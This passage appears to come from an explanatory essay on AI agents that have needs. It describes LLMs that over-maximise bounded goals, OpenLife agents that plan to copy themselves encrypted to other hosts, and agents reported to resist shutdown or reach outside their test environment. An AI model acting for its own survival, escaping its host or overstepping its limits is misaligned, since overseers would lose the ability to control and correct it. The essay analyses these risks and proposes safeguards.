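| Two unlimited goals, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Step 11 | 1,076 of A, 154 of B |
| Two unlimited goals with a hint to balance them, GPT-4o mini | Step 6 | 125 of A, 1,105 of B |

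An even split in the last two runs would have given 615 of each. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta also report, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, that the hint notably improved performance and that models usually did not recover after failing in this way.

These runs are selected examples of failure, and some trials went well to the end. Pihlakas and Kuriakose give no overall failure rates, so it is unclear how common the problem was. Both models are also small and long superseded, so the results are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

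Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several causes. The models may fall back on maximising when they are uncertain, perhaps because their training added different goals together, so that success at one could make up for neglect of another. Or they may copy the pattern of their own recent answers. The worst run fits the copying explanation well. GPT-4o mini's consumption of B rose by 5 on most steps, from 15 at step 31 to 325 at step 99, as if it were continuing a number sequence. Meanwhile it kept A within a few units of its target, so it could still regulate a variable.

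Showing the models only the current state at each step could help separate these explanations, since they did not need their message history for these tasks. If the runaway consumption stopped, copying would be the likely cause.

Either way, the failures show that a language model doesn't reliably act on a limited goal just because its prompt describes one. In an agent that controls anything important, the surrounding software should therefore enforce the upper limit as well. The failures don't refute the argument for satisfiable goals, which concerns what an agent gains from its reward.

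### Whether to build such agents

Masumori and colleagues argue that an agent's concern for its own survival can help make it safe for people. They define alignment as compatibility between what different parties need to persist, rather than as obedience. An OpenLife agent depends on its budget, online platforms, human oversight and recognition by other agents, so it has a reason not to antagonise the people and services that keep it running. The researchers had not seen the agents seize resources, escalate conflicts or try to escape their containment. They add that this does not guarantee safety, since people control the agents' resources, monitor them and can stop any of them.

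Dependence restrains an agent only while it has no alternative. An agent that can rent a server from any of a hundred companies has little reason to please any one of them. The OpenLife agents' plan to move an encrypted copy elsewhere if a host fails would make them less dependent on that host. Dependence can also be a reason to control others instead of cooperating with them, as when a farmer who depends on sheep fences them in. The OpenLife agents also earned very little, so their good behaviour does not show how an agent with plenty of money would act.

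Hossaini, writing in the journal *Organisms*, is much more pessimistic about machines that sustain themselves. Hossaini points out that evolution produced agency long before intelligence, and that "dumb bacteria kill more people than smart bombs". Machines that sought energy and reproduced could spread like zebra mussels, an invasive species, without being intelligent, although most warnings about AI concern superintelligence. Hossaini proposes engineering standards that would stop machines from taking energy directly from their environment, audits of energy use to detect unexpected agents, and containment methods borrowed from epidemiology.

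The robots built so far are a long way from this, since none can make its own parts. Software is closer because it is easy to copy, and the servers that pay their own rent already reproduce. Hossaini's proposed limit on gathering energy would not affect these servers, since they buy computing from ordinary companies and an energy audit would show only normal use. The limit would still restrict a solar-powered rover that can't reproduce. A limit on unsupervised copying would address the danger more directly.

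Others would avoid the problem by building agents without needs. The standard OpenClaw prompt, which the OpenLife researchers replaced, takes this approach and includes the line "You have no independent goals". This approach makes good practical sense because people want agents to do jobs such as repairing a program or clearing a sewer, which don't require an agent to value its own survival. An agent without needs can still adapt, as a laptop does when it slows down to avoid overheating. The approach leaves little room for research into artificial life, where needs are central, but most users have no interest in that research.

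Even without needs, an agent may resist shutdown in order to finish a long task. The agents that METR investigated had no needs and still reached outside their test environment. An instruction in the prompt is also weak protection if training has led the model to behave differently.

For most work, then, an engineer can treat charge and temperature as limits on how the robot does its job, and let the owner's off switch override them. The case for giving a robot real needs is stronger where nobody can instruct or repair it for long periods, as on a distant planet. Few people there would compete with the robot for power, but people might be unable to reach its off switch.
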